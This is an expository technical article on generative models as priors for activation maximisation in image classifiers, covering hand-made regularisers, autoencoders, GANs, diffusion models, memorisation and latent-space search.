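# Generative models as priors for optimisation over natural images, and their limits

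## Why does optimising an image need a prior?

Activation maximisation is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses one neuron, starts from an arbitrary picture and has a computer alter it in small steps that each make the neuron respond more strongly. The finished picture should show something of what the neuron detects. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) notes that neuroscientists had long used a similar method, showing an animal many pictures while recording from a single cell and looking for the pictures that made the cell fire.

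Without a prior, the search usually ends in something like coloured static, which excites the neuron very strongly but means nothing to a human viewer. Most versions of the method therefore add a prior, meaning anything that makes the search favour some images regardless of how the neuron responds to them. The first priors were simple rules, such as a preference for smooth pictures. Later ones use a generative model, a network trained on examples to produce new ones like them, to keep the search near natural images, the kind that a camera records.

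People also search large collections of photographs for the ones that excite a neuron most, but the results are hard to interpret. If a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it may be detecting the bird or the branch, and we can't tell which from the photograph alone. In principle, optimisation adds only what raises the activation.

### Images, neurons and gradients

Many image networks take a square picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. We can treat the picture as a vector x of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. This space contains every photograph of that size, but it also contains every grid of random dots, and these grids vastly outnumber the photographs.

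A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. The last layer of a classifier has one such output for each class (1,000 for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs). A final operation, the softmax, turns these outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. All of these quantities depend on the input image x, so we write a(x) for whichever one is under study. The search maximises a(x), which is called the objective, and the network that computes it is called the target network.

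Activation maximisation looks for

x̂ = argmax a(x), taken over all images x.

No one can check every image, so the search follows the gradient. The gradient of a(x) with respect to the input is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training a network, computes this one as well. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture moves:

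x ← x + η ∇a(x),

where η is a small step size. The search repeats this update a few hundred or a few thousand times. It finds a local maximum at best, because a(x) has many peaks.

To optimise an image for a class, a search can maximise either the class's output before the softmax or its probability after it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the output before the softmax in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, because a search can raise a class's probability merely by pushing the other classes down. They also tried maximising the probability, which gave poorer pictures.

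### Why plain gradient ascent ends in noise

Suppose, as an illustration, that the target network is nothing but a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights whose average size is 0.01. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255. Now raise every value whose weight is positive by that one step, and lower every value whose weight is negative. Each change adds about 0.01/255 to the output, which is negligible, but there are 150,528 of them:

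150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

No one would see the difference between the two pictures, but if a(x) were a class output before the softmax, a rise of 5.9 would multiply the odds of that class by about 365 and raise a probability of 1% to roughly 79%. The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. If the signs were random and all the weights were equal in size, the typical effect on the output would be about 0.015, some 390 times smaller. This is why ordinary camera noise does no harm, while an optimiser, which can align the change in every pixel with its weight, can alter the output greatly through a tiny change to the image.

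The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a model has n inputs with an average weight size of m, changing each input by at most ε can increase the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. The paper used this to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a small deliberate change causes a network to misclassify. A change the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to alter how GoogLeNet, then a well-known classifier, labelled a photograph. In a test more relevant to visualisation, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, then displayed the most damaging change to its input. The pattern had no obvious connection with 3s or 7s to a human eye. Following the gradient of even a simple, accurate model therefore does not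 necessarily produce anything recognisable.

It is less certain how far this applies to deep networks. The point holds for linear classifiers, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives the high dimension of images as a potential cause of adversarial examples. But deep networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that they are linear around each input. The results contradicted it. Between a normal input and its adversarial counterpart, the network's function did not stay on one linear piece, and it bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Many small contributions can still add up, since a function can bend often and keep increasing. But the worked example is best taken as showing that invisible changes can be enough, not as a full account of why real networks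 respond to them.

The design of the networks probably contributes too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, observe that many layers shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, and that each such layer creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient on its way back to the pixels. These patterns add up over repeated updates. Olah and his co-authors say they do not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns (detail that alternates rapidly from pixel to pixel) form.

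*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration that an unconstrained search can end in unrecognisable images that a classifier labels with near-certainty. The researchers had hoped the images would be recognisable. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It mutates images at random and keeps whichever the network rates highest for each class. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, 200 generations gave a median confidence of 99.99% for images that looked nothing like digits. Pixel-by-pixel mutation was less effective against AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. After 20,000 generations the median was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had images at 99% or more. When the algorithm instead composed its images from mathematical functions of position, which favour symmetry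 and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images, at 99.99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images", and tried to fix the problem by adding a class for them and retraining. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference with the digit network. With ImageNet, the median confidence for new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had partly learned to spot the drawing method, since it put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made in the same way into the fooling class. These networks are long out of date, and little can be inferred about present ones from the percentages, but the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues preferred has lasted. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and in a space of so many dimensions the region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the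 region that photographs of starfish occupy. Its training did not cover the rest of that region, and a search that only tries to raise the classifier's score can easily end up there.

### Priors made by hand

The usual remedy is to maximise a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the objective and R(x) is a penalty. Some methods instead clean up the image between steps, which has much the same effect and allows operations that have no gradient.

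The simplest penalty is on the norm, the overall size of the pixel values measured from the average image. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximised the class output minus λ‖x‖², which produced images with recognisable dog faces and fox ears. The penalty stops a few extreme pixels from dominating, but it does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves ‖x‖² unchanged.

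Blurring the image between steps constrains its smallest-scale arrangement by suppressing rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. This removes real edges, fur and grass along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but preserves the edges between them, helps somewhat. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) combined blurring with norm decay and found that the two together left small, smooth values everywhere, because nearly every pixel can still add a little to the activation. They therefore also set the faintest pixels to zero.

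Total variation penalises the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels across an image. If the sum uses absolute differences, the penalty for a clean edge is the change in pixel value across it times its length, however abrupt the change is, while a patch of static gets a large penalty. Total variation therefore favours flat areas with sharp outlines, as in a cartoon. It still penalises fine texture heavily, and it does nothing to make the outlines form an object.

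Jitter shifts the picture by a few random pixels before each optimisation step, often with a slight rotation or change of scale. A pattern that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its advantage, because the next shift breaks the alignment. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations were very effective, especially alongside a penalty on high frequencies. But a fragment of an object can still excite the neuron after a small shift, and so can many copies of it. Copies can even increase the network's confidence, which often dropped a little when Nguyen and his co-authors deleted repeated elements from their fooling images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by the same three researchers, adds a five-phase schedule that biases changes towards the middle of the picture, so that a single object forms there. This gave far fewer duplicated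 fragments, but it relies on where photographers tend to point the camera and includes no information about how objects are built.

The Fourier parameterisation that Olah and colleagues adopted works differently from all of these. It describes the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave instead of individual pixels. In photographs the broad waves carry most of the energy. The method rescales the waves so that all frequencies count equally, and separates the colour channels in a similar way, so a step of a given size mostly changes broad structure. This changes which direction is steepest and how fast the search moves, but it adds no penalty, so every image keeps the activation it had before and the maxima stay where they were. Olah and colleagues could not decide whether the parameterisation is a prior or only speeds up the search. Their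 pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search had not yet reached a maximum, but the parameterisation reduced high-frequency patterns even when they used no other regularisation. For their published images, they ran 2,560 steps in this space and also applied jitter of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%.

MACO, a later variant that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns the idea into a real constraint. It fixes the strength of every wave at values typical of natural images and lets the search change only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it as a way to obtain readable pictures from large modern networks without a learned image model. MACO rules out any excess of fine detail, but it leaves the phases free, and they carry most of the structure that makes a scene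 recognisable. With random phases, the same wave strengths produce something like clouds.

All these rules concern neighbouring pixels or overall amounts. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such priors match only the local statistics of natural images. Their example is a "bell pepper" output that shows scattered pieces of pepper but never a whole one. The network may have learned only shiny green skin, or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like and adding more skin was easier for the search. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, met a similar ambiguity when they applied Fourier parameterisation with jitter, scaling and rotation to four networks. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, gave clusters of repeated ladybirds and butterflies, while a vision transformer (a network that compares patches across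 the whole image) gave diffuse pictures without clear boundaries. They attribute the repetition to MobileNet's reliance on local features. That may be right, but the prior permits repetition, so the repetition could also come from the search.

### The missing factor

Probability theory gives a tidier way to put the problem. Let y stand for the event that the classifier names a particular class, and p(x) for the probability density of natural images, high at photographs and close to zero at static. Bayes' rule then gives the density of natural images that belong to the class:

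p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x).

The classifier supplies only p(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product p(y|x)p(x) into a sum, so a search for the image that maximises p(x|y) can add two gradients at each step, one towards images that the classifier assigns to the class and one towards images that are more probable in general. Nguyen and colleagues show in the survey that plain activation maximisation assumes a uniform p(x), under which static is as likely as a street scene. The norm penalty assumes a Gaussian p(x) centred on the average image, with λ = 1/(2σ²). Blur, total variation and jitter are other rough approximations of p(x).

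Improving the objective alone would not help, because the classifier's probability cannot exceed 1. Once an image has reached 99.99%, no other image can score much higher. If an image of static and a photograph of a starfish both score that high, only p(x) can separate them.

The same scheme works for the activation a(x) of a hidden neuron, even though an activation is not a probability. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) multiply p(x) by exp(βa(x)), where β sets how much the activation counts. They prove that, of all distributions whose average activation reaches a given level, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the two densities). If a(x) is log p(y|x) and β is 1, the result is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Zhou and colleagues also object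 to searching for a single peak, as activation maximisation does, because the most probable image may be quite untypical. Under the Gaussian prior, for example, the most probable image is the blank average, but in 150,528 dimensions nearly all images drawn from the prior lie about 388σ away from it. Sampling from the distribution avoids this problem but requires a harder computation.

Either way, someone has to provide p(x). Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model of p(x) might expose fooling images by their low probability, but said that the generative models of the time did not scale to images like those in ImageNet. By 2016 that had begun to change. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) restricted the search to images that a trained generator could produce. Optimising for the classifier's output neurons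 now produced whole objects, where the hand-made rules had produced scattered fragments.

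## How do generative models learn what natural images look like?

The generator that replaced hand-made rules in 2016 is one of many kinds of generative model, which differ in what they provide for a search. Researchers train these models on photographs to reduce a loss, a measure of error, and their choice of loss largely determines what the model provides. Some models provide a range, the set of all images that the generator can produce. Some provide an estimate of the density p(x), so that a search can compare two images and choose the more probable one. Others provide the score function, the gradient of log p(x), which points from an image towards more probable images. The score function is enough for a gradient search, because it is the term that Bayes' rule adds to the classifier's gradient.

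### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that researchers train together. The encoder E turns an image x into a code z = E(x), a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder G turns the code back into an image. The space of codes that the decoder accepts is the latent space. Training reduces the reconstruction loss,

‖x − G(E(x))‖²,

which is the squared difference between a photograph and its reconstruction, averaged over the collection.

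The short code acts as a bottleneck. The two networks can't simply copy a picture's 150,528 colour values through 1,000 numbers, so they can keep the loss low only by exploiting regularities in photographs, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The bottleneck also limits the range of G to a surface of at most 1,000 dimensions in the 150,528-dimensional space of images.

A plain autoencoder does not give a probability density over images. Its loss compares each photograph with its own reconstruction, and an image that is easy to reconstruct need not be common. The autoencoder may reconstruct a uniform grey rectangle almost perfectly, although photographs of grey rectangles are rare. It also provides no way to sample new images. The encoder may place the codes of photographs in scattered clusters, and training never uses codes from the gaps between them. A random code will often fall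 in a gap and decode to a blur. A search through the latent space can also return these blurs, because they are within the decoder's range.

### From denoising to the score function

A denoising autoencoder has the harder task of recovering a photograph x from a noisy copy x̃. During training, a program makes x̃ by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of x. The loss is ‖x − R(x̃)‖², where R is the whole network. Many clean images could have produced the same x̃, so no network can always recover the original. The output with the lowest expected squared error is m(x̃), the average of these clean images, each weighted by its probability given x̃.

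There is a simple relation between m(x̃) and the score function. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, credit it to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961) and give a proof along these lines. The density of noisy images is the density of clean ones blurred by the noise:

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) g(x̃ − x) dx, where g(u) ∝ exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²).

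Differentiating g(x̃ − x) with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ², so

∇p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) g(x̃ − x) (x − x̃)/σ² dx.

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x̃). The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(x̃). On the right, p(x) g(x̃ − x)/p_σ(x̃) is the probability density of the clean image given the noisy one, by Bayes' rule, so the integral is just an average of (x − x̃)/σ² over the candidates:

∇log p_σ(x̃) = (m(x̃) − x̃)/σ².

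A well-trained denoiser has R ≈ m. If the noise is slight, the blurred density is close to the original, and for any input x

(R(x) − x)/σ² ≈ ∇log p(x).

In other words, the correction that a denoiser makes to an image points towards more probable images.

To check this in one dimension, let each "image" be a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the true score function is −x, which is −2 at x = 2. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 raises the variance to 1.01, and the best denoiser multiplies its input by 1/1.01. It turns 2 into 1.9802, so the formula gives (1.9802 − 2)/0.01 = −1.98. This differs slightly from −2 because it is the exact score of the noisy density, which is a blurred version of the original. At σ = 1 the same formula gives −1, half the true value.

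Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used a denoising autoencoder as a prior for activation maximisation. The autoencoder can't compute an image's probability, p(x), but it approximates the gradient of log p(x), which plain activation maximisation lacks. On raw pixels, the autoencoder modelled photographs poorly, and the search moved slowly from one kind of image to another.

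The size of the noise may be part of the difficulty. With colour values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1 moves a photograph in 150,528 dimensions by a distance of about 39. Uniform random static lies at least about 112 from any photograph. Training a denoiser only at σ = 0.1 therefore includes nothing like static, and its output on static could be almost anything. Raising σ would cover more of the space but would blur the density.

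### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling, and separately Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, published the variational autoencoder in 2014. It fills the gaps in a plain autoencoder's latent space. For each image the encoder produces a small Gaussian cloud of codes, q(z|x), with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the code. Training draws a code at random from the cloud and decodes it. The loss has two terms:

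−(average of log p(x|z) over codes z from q(z|x)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. If the decoder's errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance, it equals the squared error up to scaling and a constant. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's cloud and a fixed distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each number in the code then adds

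½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

to the loss. This is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, in which case the code carries no information about the image. A more precise code further out, with μ = 2 and s = 0.1, costs 3.8, which is worth paying only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than that. The clouds consequently spread out and crowd together around the origin, and nearby codes have to decode to similar images. To make a new image, one draws a code from p(z) and decodes it.

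The negative of the whole loss is a lower bound on log p(x), known as the evidence lower bound. In principle, a search can therefore use a variational autoencoder's range, its simple density over codes, and its lower bound on the density of images.

In practice, much of this no longer holds. Dieleman (2025) observes in *Generative modelling in latent space* that the full divergence term limits the information in the code so much that reconstructions are poor. Developers therefore usually shrink the term by several orders of magnitude, and the training objective is then no longer a bound on the likelihood. Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the weakened term does little more than suppress outliers and keep the codes to a reasonable scale. Even with the full term, the codes of all the training images together rarely form a true Gaussian. So keeping the code close to the origin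 during a search doesn't guarantee typical images.

### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Bengio and others introduced in 2014, needs no encoder and makes no comparison with any particular photograph. A generator G turns random codes into images. A second network, the discriminator D, receives either a photograph or a generated image and outputs the probability that it is a photograph. Both networks train on the quantity

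average of log D(x) over photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes.

Training adjusts the discriminator D to raise this number and the generator G to lower it. The squared error of an autoencoder favours a blurred average whenever several sharp images are possible. A discriminator can easily detect blur, so the generator has to produce one of the sharp images instead.

The generator offers a range and a simple distribution over codes, but no density. It might seem that the discriminator could provide one, since the best possible discriminator for a given generator is

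D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + p_G(x)),

where p_G is the density of generated images. But this depends only on the ratio of the two densities. If training succeeds completely, they are equal and D is ½ for every image, common or rare. The loss also puts little pressure on the generator to cover everything. Adversarial training tends to drop some kinds of image altogether, and a search through the range cannot reach what the generator never learned to make.

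### Diffusion models

A diffusion model extends the denoising autoencoder from one noise level to many. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a randomly chosen photograph, from almost none to enough to hide the picture, and the network learns to remove it. The loss is the same squared error as before, averaged over noise levels. Many versions predict the noise instead of the clean image. The two are equivalent because subtracting either one from the noisy image gives the other.

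By the identity above, the network approximates the score functions of a series of densities, from a heavily blurred one that covers the static to a sharp one close to p(x). To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down the series, forming broad structure before fine detail. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' sampler starts at σ = 1. At each step it moves the image 1% of the way towards the denoiser's output and adds a little fresh noise, and it stops once the remaining noise has fallen to 0.05.

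The quality of the denoising limits how wrong the resulting density can be. If MSE(σ) is the network's mean squared error at noise level σ and MSE*(σ) is that of the best possible denoiser, then

KL(p ‖ p_model) ≤ ∫ (MSE(σ) − MSE*(σ)) σ⁻³ dσ.

A denoiser that was perfect at all noise levels would therefore give exactly the right density. Because of the factor σ⁻³, a given excess error matters much more when the noise is slight. Developers usually choose other weights. Dieleman regards the usual diffusion loss as a kind of perceptual loss, because its weighting of noise levels emphasises what people notice. A network of limited capacity will be most accurate at the noise levels with large weights.

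A diffusion model mainly gives an optimiser the score function at every noise level, and it represents the density only implicitly. The optimiser can add the gradient of its own objective to the denoising steps, a technique called guidance.

### Two-stage models

Most current image generators combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model. In the usual method, described by Dieleman in April 2025, developers train the autoencoder and freeze it, then pass the training photographs through the encoder and train the diffusion model on the resulting codes. To make a picture, the diffusion model turns noise into a code, and the decoder converts the code into pixels in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues built the best-known early version in 2021, and it became the basis of Stable Diffusion.

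The extra stage is there mainly to reduce computation, which matters because a diffusion model has to run its network many times for each picture. In one of Dieleman's examples, an encoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with eight numbers at each, reducing 196,608 numbers to 8,192, a factor of 24. Most of the discarded information is detail that people would not notice.

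The information that the first stage preserves depends on its training losses, and developers usually combine three. The pixel loss is the squared error, or sometimes the absolute error. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so fine detail contributes little to this loss. Training with the pixel loss alone preserves layout and colour but loses the texture of fur and grass.

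The perceptual loss runs the photograph and its reconstruction through another trained network, which stays frozen, and compares the network's activations for the two images. This restores much of the fine detail. But the loss only penalises differences that the network responds to, so the prior ends up with some of the sensitivities of an image network much like the ones under study.

The adversarial loss adds a discriminator that compares photographs with reconstructions. This loss favours realistic output even where it differs from the original. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, a reconstruction can have entirely different blades of grass and still look identical to the original when the two are side by side. The difference is visible only when flipping between them. An error of similar size in the dog's eyes would be obvious. A good code can therefore record only that an area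 contains grass and leave the decoder to generate the individual blades, so some of the fine texture in an optimised picture may come from the decoder.

The pixel loss is still needed because the other two losses are hard to optimise and can lead to bad solutions. Combining the three predates the two-stage recipe. Nguyen and colleagues report that the 2016 generator for activation maximisation was trained on a pixel loss, an adversarial loss and a loss comparing features inside AlexNet.

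The codes have changed more than the losses. The 2016 generator received a single list of features from one of AlexNet's later layers, which summarised the whole picture. Present codes keep the grid of the image, and Dieleman likes to think of them as "advanced pixels". Displayed as colours, Stable Diffusion's codes look like noisy, low-resolution versions of the pictures, with the animals still recognisable. A decoder of this kind probably restricts texture much more than composition, because a search can rearrange the grid almost as freely as it could rearrange pixels. Most of what the system has learned about the arrangement of objects must then be in the diffusion model, whose score function applies to codes, not images.

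Developers were still changing the method in 2025. Some had moved to coarser grids with more numbers at each position, shrinking each side of the picture by a factor of up to 64. Others trained the codes to predict the features of DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images. Still others used diffusion models as decoders, which need no adversarial loss but take longer to run. Diffusion directly on pixels worked well even at fairly high resolution, though Dieleman judged it not yet cost-effective.

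### Why diffusion models do not simply copy

With a finite training set, the denoiser that minimises the loss is easy to write down:

R(x̃) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x̃ − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) and the weights sum to 1.

The ideal denoiser for a finite training set averages the training images, giving most weight to those nearest the noisy input. With noise of standard deviation 1, if one image's squared distance from the input is 10 less than another's, the closer image gets about 148 times the weight. Each sampling step towards an image increases that image's weight, so the next average is even closer to it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this feedback makes the sampler end on a single training image.

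So a diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. As a prior, it would be little better than a collection of dataset examples, the real images that researchers select because they strongly activate a unit. More photographs would not solve the problem, because the number required grows exponentially with the dimension of the images (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*). Some copying does happen, and the same paper cites investigations that recovered training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. But models with enough training data mostly produce new images, so something must keep them from minimising the loss perfectly.

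Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of celebrity faces, 80 by 80 pixels in size, and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images per network, each reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs looked like distorted training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the training images of either. At that point, the learned density barely depended on which photographs were in the training set. The density could still be wrong, because two networks with the same design could make the same errors.

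The researchers then looked for what the networks had in common. They had removed the additive constants from the network, so that near any noisy image it acts as a matrix, which one can break down into patterns eₖ and factors λₖ:

R(x̃) = Σ λₖ ⟨x̃, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

A pattern with a factor near 1 passes through almost unchanged, and one with a factor near 0 disappears. The surviving patterns, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues call geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, were ripples that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas. Such patterns suit pictures made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, and the networks came close to the best possible denoising on artificial pictures of that kind.

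The networks also used the ripples where they did not help. Pictures of a single disc that varies in position, size and brightness have only five degrees of freedom, so when the noise is slight, an ideal denoiser would keep just five patterns. The trained network kept those five and added ripples, which made it less accurate. In another test, the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same fixed way. This lost no information, so an ideal denoiser would have done equally well, but the network did much worse. The preference for contours and smooth regions therefore comes partly from the network's design. Clean outlines in an optimised picture could come from that design as well as from the outlines in real photographs.

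Kamb and Ganguli give a more specific account for convolutional networks, which compute each output from a limited neighbourhood of pixels and apply the same weights at every position. They derived the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It takes the weighted average described above, but over small patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of a generated image can therefore draw on different training images, and the result is a mosaic of patches that agree with their neighbours. If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels, the denoiser can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

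The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the outputs on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. The median r², the share of pixel variation that the formula accounts for, was around 0.9 or higher (the abstract and main text give slightly different figures). The formula even reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of sampling, each pixel depends on a region less than about five pixels wide, which doesn't show how many legs the rest of the picture already has. The formula depends partly on the networks, because Kamb and Ganguli calibrated its patch size at each noise level to them. It also fitted less well, with a median r² of 0.77, when the network included attention layers, which combine information from across the whole image.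 These layers often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic of patches.

Many newer models rely on attention much more heavily, which limits both explanations. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of harmonic patterns in convolutional networks, but found that transformers do not appear to produce them.

It is also unclear whether the restriction to small neighbourhoods comes from the network. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the photographs. Nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies mostly on nearby pixels. On specialised collections, the pattern of dependence was very different. The team used these correlations to build a formula that matched trained networks better than earlier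 hand-designed formulas did.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reply that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of the U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, on the same 1,000 faces. With three shrinking stages, it made new, fairly realistic faces. With four, it mostly copied training images, and with two, the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, although each output still depended on the same area of the input. Since the data were identical throughout, neither the data alone nor the size of the neighbourhood alone can explain all these differences. But Kadkhodaie's networks were between copying and generalising at 1,000 faces, so small changes in design may matter less with a larger training set.

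Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. For a network with four million parameters, the samples became good after about 100,000 steps, however many images there were. Copying began later for larger training sets, after roughly 300 steps per image, or 3 million steps for 10,000 images. The delay persisted when every update used the whole training set, so the number of times the network saw each image does not explain it. They attribute it to the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn the smooth part of the ideal score function, which is nearly the same for any sample of photographs. They learn the irregular part, which leads to individual training images, much later, and training usually stops before then. Above a certain number of images, the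 network lacks the capacity to copy them however long it trains.

These explanations are compatible, but nobody has established how they fit together. Marion and Wu (2026) say in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the interactions between capacity, training and architecture remain unclear. They want researchers to focus less on why models avoid copying and more on what models learn before copying begins. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) adds that earlier theories could not predict when powerful models stop copying on complex image datasets.

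A good fit to the training loss does not determine what a model will generate. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) cites evidence that models can overfit the loss and still produce new images. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests how this could happen. Noisy versions of the training images occupy thin shells around them, where the network approaches the solution that copies training images. Sampling leaves these shells after a few steps and continues through regions where training never corrected the network directly. If that is right, a search guided by a diffusion model depends mainly on how the network extrapolates, and the gradient of an objective could push the search even further from the images that training covered.

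## How does searching a latent space constrain optimisation?

A trained generator G turns a code z into an image, so a search can vary the code instead of the pixels. The problem becomes

ẑ = argmax [a(G(z)) − R(z)], taken over all codes z,

where a is the objective and R is an optional penalty on unlikely codes. The generator and the target network both stay fixed. At each step, the computer runs the code through the generator and the resulting image through the target network, then passes the gradient back along the same route. By the chain rule,

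∇_z a(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓ a(x), where x = G(z).

Here J is the Jacobian of the generator, a table of how fast each colour value in the image changes with each number in the code. The pixel gradient ∇ₓ a(x) is the same one that produces static in plain activation maximisation. Multiplying it by Jᵀ discards every part that a small change to the code can't produce.

To see how much this can remove, suppose G is linear, with 4,096 numbers in the code and 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 colour values in the image, and the columns of J are perpendicular unit vectors. A pixel gradient in a random direction then keeps on average 4,096/154,587, or 2.6%, of its squared length, while a gradient that points towards another image in the range keeps all of it. The 2.6% figure is only an illustration, because real generators are not linear and real pixel gradients are not random. But changing the code cannot produce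 most of the tiny independent pixel changes that add up to static. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the changes that remain as more coherent than changes to separate pixels.

The generator imposes a hard constraint because the search can only return images within the generator's range, however strongly other images would excite the neuron. The penalty R(z) is a soft constraint, so the search can still return an unlikely code if the gain in activation exceeds the penalty. No choice of R will produce a giraffe if the generator can't draw one. If the generator's range includes unnatural images, such as the blurs between an autoencoder's clusters of codes, only R discourages the search from returning them.

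### Deep generator network activation maximisation

The 2016 method that produced whole objects is called deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM. Nguyen and colleagues took their generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained it to run part of the classifier CaffeNet backwards. CaffeNet is a minor variant of AlexNet and has eight layers. The sixth, fc6, is the first in which every neuron receives input from the whole picture. A photograph produces 4,096 activations in this layer, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. CaffeNet therefore acts as the encoder of an autoencoder, although it had already learned to classify images and stayed frozen while the generator trained.

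To visualise a neuron, the search looks for 4,096 numbers that the generator turns into an exciting image. It maximises

a(G(z)) − 0.005‖z‖

and clips each number to between zero and three standard deviations, which Nguyen and colleagues worked out from the codes of a set of photographs. The lower limit is zero because neurons in fc6 never have negative activations. The clipping improved the pictures substantially. But it limits each number separately, so it permits a code in which all 4,096 numbers are near their maximum, which no photograph is likely to produce. Nguyen and colleagues called it a primitive prior and said that their generator was not a true generative model, because it came with no distribution over codes. A conference reviewer of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues asked why they had not used the variational models from the same work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which have such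 a distribution and would have made the clipping unnecessary.

The researchers chose the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size by trying random combinations and keeping the one that produced the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognisable it was. The soft part of the constraint was therefore tuned to what looked good to people, which partly explains why the pictures are clear.

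They also compared generators trained to invert different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, usually gave pictures full of repeated fragments. Codes from the sixth and seventh layers gave much more coherent objects. The sixth layer, fc6, gave the best pictures, even though generators that invert lower layers reconstruct photographs far more accurately.

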